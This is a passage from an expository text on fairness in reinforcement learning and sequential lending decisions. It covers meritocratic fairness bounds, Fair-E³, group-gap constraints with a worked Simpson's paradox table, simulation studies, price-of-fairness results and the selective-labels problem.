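Meritocratic fairness, which forbids favouring a worse candidate while learning, also needs a new definition when decisions have consequences. If "worse" meant a lower immediate reward, an employer could never favour a less productive trainee who would become the best worker. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues therefore judge actions by their long-term value in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which predates the 2024 survey of the same name. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. An algorithm that has seen history $h$ and chooses $a$ with probability $p(a\mid s,h)$ must satisfy

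$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\ \Rightarrow\ p(a\mid s,h)\ge p(a'\mid s,h)$$

for every pair of actions in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$. At least one optimal policy always obeys this rule, so as in a bandit problem, the whole cost comes from learning.

The fairness constraint can slow learning enormously. In a corridor of 20 states, for example, suppose the learner can go right to the next state or left back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. Left and right are equally good everywhere if the last state gives 0.5, but right is always better if it gives 1. The learner can't find out which is true until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose left and right with equal probability.

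Reaching the end takes 19 correct moves in a row, which happens once in $2^{19}=524,288$ attempts. An unconstrained learner goes right 19 times. If each state had four actions and only one led forward, a fair learner would need about 275 billion attempts. Jabbari and colleagues prove that with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a fair algorithm can need on the order of $k^n$ rounds to come close to the best policy, while the number of rounds ordinary algorithms need grows only polynomially.

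Allowing a small preference for the wrong action hardly helps. If the two probabilities may differ by 10 percentage points, the learner can go right 55% of the time, but it still needs about 86,000 attempts. The number of rounds remains exponential in the number of states.

The more useful relaxation lets the algorithm favour a worse action if its long-term value is within $\alpha$ of the better one's. Discounting then makes the problem easier, because a reward many steps away adds less than $\alpha$ to the value of a step taken now. The number of rounds no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows roughly like $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With two actions, that is about 1,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $10^{30}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so the rule requires the most rounds when decision-makers give the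 most weight to long-term effects.

Jabbari and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-E³, satisfies the relaxed rule:

1. In a state it doesn't know well, it takes a series of random actions and records the results.
2. After enough of these trials, it counts the state as known and discards actions whose estimated value is clearly below the best.
3. In a known state, it uses the remaining actions to head for an unknown state if it has a good enough chance of reaching one soon.
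4. Otherwise, it follows the most rewarding plan that the remaining actions allow.

The algorithm's guaranteed learning time is polynomial in everything except $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no algorithm that obeys the relaxed rule can avoid that exception. The guarantee has little practical value, because for 20 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and tolerances of 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{29}$ rounds before constants, far more than it would take to cross the corridor by luck. The algorithm's advantage is that its learning time grows more slowly with the number of states. Doubling the states from 20 to 40 multiplies the $n^5$ term in the bound by 32, but makes the corridor about a million times harder for an exactly fair learner.

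Like the one-step rule, this definition measures value to the decision-maker. It therefore allows an employer to prefer one of two equally productive candidates because hiring that person would attract better applicants later, though the rejected candidate might reasonably call this unfair.

### Limits on the gap between groups

Most later work constrains groups instead of single actions. Let $u_t$ be the benefit that a member of group $g$ receives in round $t$, such as a loan or an increase in wealth. The group's expected return under policy $\pi$ is $J_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t u_t\mid g\big]$. The decision-maker then solves

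$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_A(\pi)-J_B(\pi)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is its own return. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as it does in supervised training. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates it by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(|J_A-J_B|-\varepsilon)\big).$$

While group A is ahead, the policy update subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of benefit to group A and adds $\lambda$ for each unit to group B. At $\lambda=0.2$, a loan that gives someone in group B one unit of benefit is attractive even if it loses the lender 0.1, because its adjusted reward is +0.1. The lender refuses a loan that gives someone in group A the same benefit and earns 0.15, because its adjusted reward is −0.05.

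A step-by-step constraint instead limits the gap in every round and needs multipliers for each round. It doesn't guarantee a small gap in the long run, because a gap of 0.05 per round that always favours the same group adds up to a return gap of 0.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. The groups' rates over all rounds can also differ even if the gap in each round is zero. Suppose a lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly in two successive years, but credit is tighter in the second, when most of group B's creditworthy applicants apply. Over the two years together, the lender can then approve a smaller share of creditworthy applicants from group B than from group A.

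| Creditworthy applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Year 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Both years | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

To equalise the two-year rates, the lender could approve 210 of group B's applicants in year 2 instead of 150. That gives both groups 72.5% overall but creates a 20-point gap in year 2, so no policy with these yearly rates for group A can meet both constraints exactly. The same problem also occurred in D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, where enforcing equal true positive rates at every step did not equalise them over the whole run (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). This mismatch is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data fails when the parts are combined.

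Each kind of constraint has a drawback that the other avoids. A long-run limit lets a lender treat group B unfairly this year and make up for it next year, which doesn't help the people it refused this year. A step-by-step limit can forbid a temporary preference that would make later preferences unnecessary. A step-by-step limit seems better suited to decisions where each applicant has a claim to equal treatment, and a long-run limit to programmes meant to change a group's circumstances.

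### Equal decisions with unequal wealth

Palit and colleagues compared constraints on decisions with constraints on outcomes in a simulated population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on US census data. Repaying a loan makes a borrower wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received loans, so the lender's decisions also influence who applies. The table shows the results for a learning algorithm that takes this into account. The last column is the men's gain in average wealth divided by the women's.

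| Constraint | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Gap in average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The equal-opportunity lender met its constraint early, so the multiplier fell to its minimum and the lender went back to maximising profit. Men started out wealthier and applied more, and by the end they had received about four times as many loans per person. The equal-opportunity constraint covers only applicants, and women gradually stopped applying. Under the wealth constraint, the multiplier kept changing because the gap repeatedly began to reopen, and nearly everyone eventually got a loan.

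Few lenders would agree with Palit and colleagues that a one-third loss of profit is modest. The simulation also leaves out the harm that Liu and colleagues warn about. In it, a default costs the lender money but doesn't reduce the borrower's wealth, so generous lending can't hurt anyone who borrows. The learning algorithm mattered as much as the constraint. A standard algorithm with the same wealth constraint earned only 0.37 million and made women's wealth grow about five times as fast as men's.

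Even a constraint that closes the gap between groups may have to stay in place. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly opens temporary gaps between them. A very small advantage for one group can make the gap permanent.

### The price over one round and over many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a lender loses by keeping the groups' average scores within $\alpha$ of each other. They define the price of fairness as

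$$\max_I\left(1-\frac{\text{best profit under the constraint}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right),$$

where the maximum runs over all possible situations $I$. Over a single round, the price approaches 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero. This remains true for two nearly identical groups if the lender may not make loans that both lose money and lower the borrower's expected score.

In a small example, two groups of 1,000 people have the same average score, and 990 people in each are equally bad risks. The other ten in group A are five excellent risks and five terrible ones. The other ten in group B are all mediocre, and loans would lower their scores on average. The lender can profit only by lending to the five excellent risks. Those loans raise group A's average, and the lender has no harmless way to raise group B's, so it must give up all its profit to keep the averages exactly equal.

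With Liu and colleagues' score changes and a 95% chance of repayment, however, the five loans raise group A's average by only about a third of a point. A slack of half a point would eliminate the loss. The theorem shows that similar groups don't guarantee a small loss, but it gives little indication of how much a typical lender would lose.

Over many rounds, the lender can invest in people whose loans lose money at first but raise their expected scores. In Liu and colleagues' model with a four-to-one loss ratio, these are applicants with a 67–80% chance of repaying. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind can close the gap at a low price relative to the lender's earnings. Suppose the investment costs $1,000 in total and the lender otherwise earns $500 a year. The price is then 100% of those earnings over two years but only 10% over 20. Jabbari and Wang also tested their results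 on synthetic data and US credit scores. A lender that expects its borrowers to take their next loan elsewhere has much less reason to invest, since a competitor would collect the return.

### Hiring, fraud checks and missing outcomes

A designer may not know in advance how much performance to give up or which definition of fairness to use, so Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, treat each definition as a separate reward and train a range of policies for people to choose from. For example, the reward for demographic parity is zero if an employer has hired men and women at the same rate over some period, and −0.10 if it has hired 30% of men and 20% of women. The length of that period determines whether the constraint is closer to a step-by-step or a long-run one.

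The framework was tested in two simulators built from real data distributions. In one, the algorithm hires people to build a strong team. In the other, it decides which card transactions to check for fraud, and fairness means spreading the burden of checks evenly among genuine customers. In both settings, the framework found fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. Policies that were fair to groups were not necessarily fair to individuals, or the reverse, so a designer who wants both kinds of fairness has to include both in the objectives.

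Equal opportunity is hard to measure with selective labels, where a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a fairness constraint can fail badly if the lender ignores this problem. Among accepted applicants, the true positive rate is 100% in every group by definition, so the measured gap between groups is always zero, regardless of whom the lender rejects.

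The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but the model's mistakes then distort the gap. If the fairness measure is the share of each group that would repay, the measured gap is

$$\tilde\Delta_t=\Delta_t+r_A\epsilon_A-r_B\epsilon_B,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the true gap, $r_g$ the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses, and $\epsilon_g$ the amount by which the model overestimates repayment among them. Suppose the true shares are 60% and 40%, and the lender refuses 60% of group B. If the model overestimates repayment among these people by 10 points and makes no error in group A, the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20. A learning algorithm could come to exploit such errors, because they shrink the measured gap without helping anyone.

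The true gap stays within 5 points if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most 2.5. In the example, that would limit the model's average error among group B's refused applicants to about 4 points. The lender can't observe that error, so the algorithm estimates it from people it accepted earlier, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. It also explores more, which makes the estimate more stable. In partly synthetic environments, the algorithm came close to the fairness and reward of one that had access to everyone's true outcome.

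### From simulation to real borrowers

None of these studies imposed a constraint on real applicants and followed what happened to them. Several use real credit scores or census records to describe the starting population, but the researchers assumed how that population would respond. The 75 and 150 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment are assumptions, and changing them or the lender's costs can turn a helpful constraint into a harmful one. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness in lending, policing and opioid risk scoring, compares its results with earlier analyses but doesn't check them against real-world outcomes.

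Direct tests are hard to arrange. Palit and colleagues note that ordinary credit data record a population under one fixed lending policy, so the data can't show how people would respond to a different one. A live trial would require deploying rules that researchers expect to harm some group, which would be hard to defend ethically and could break fair-lending law.

Lenders could still learn something from past decisions. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so comparing their credit scores a few years later would show how a loan affects a borderline borrower. This would replace some of the assumed numbers with measured ones, but it wouldn't show how loans affect people far below the cut-off, who would receive loans under a strict parity constraint.
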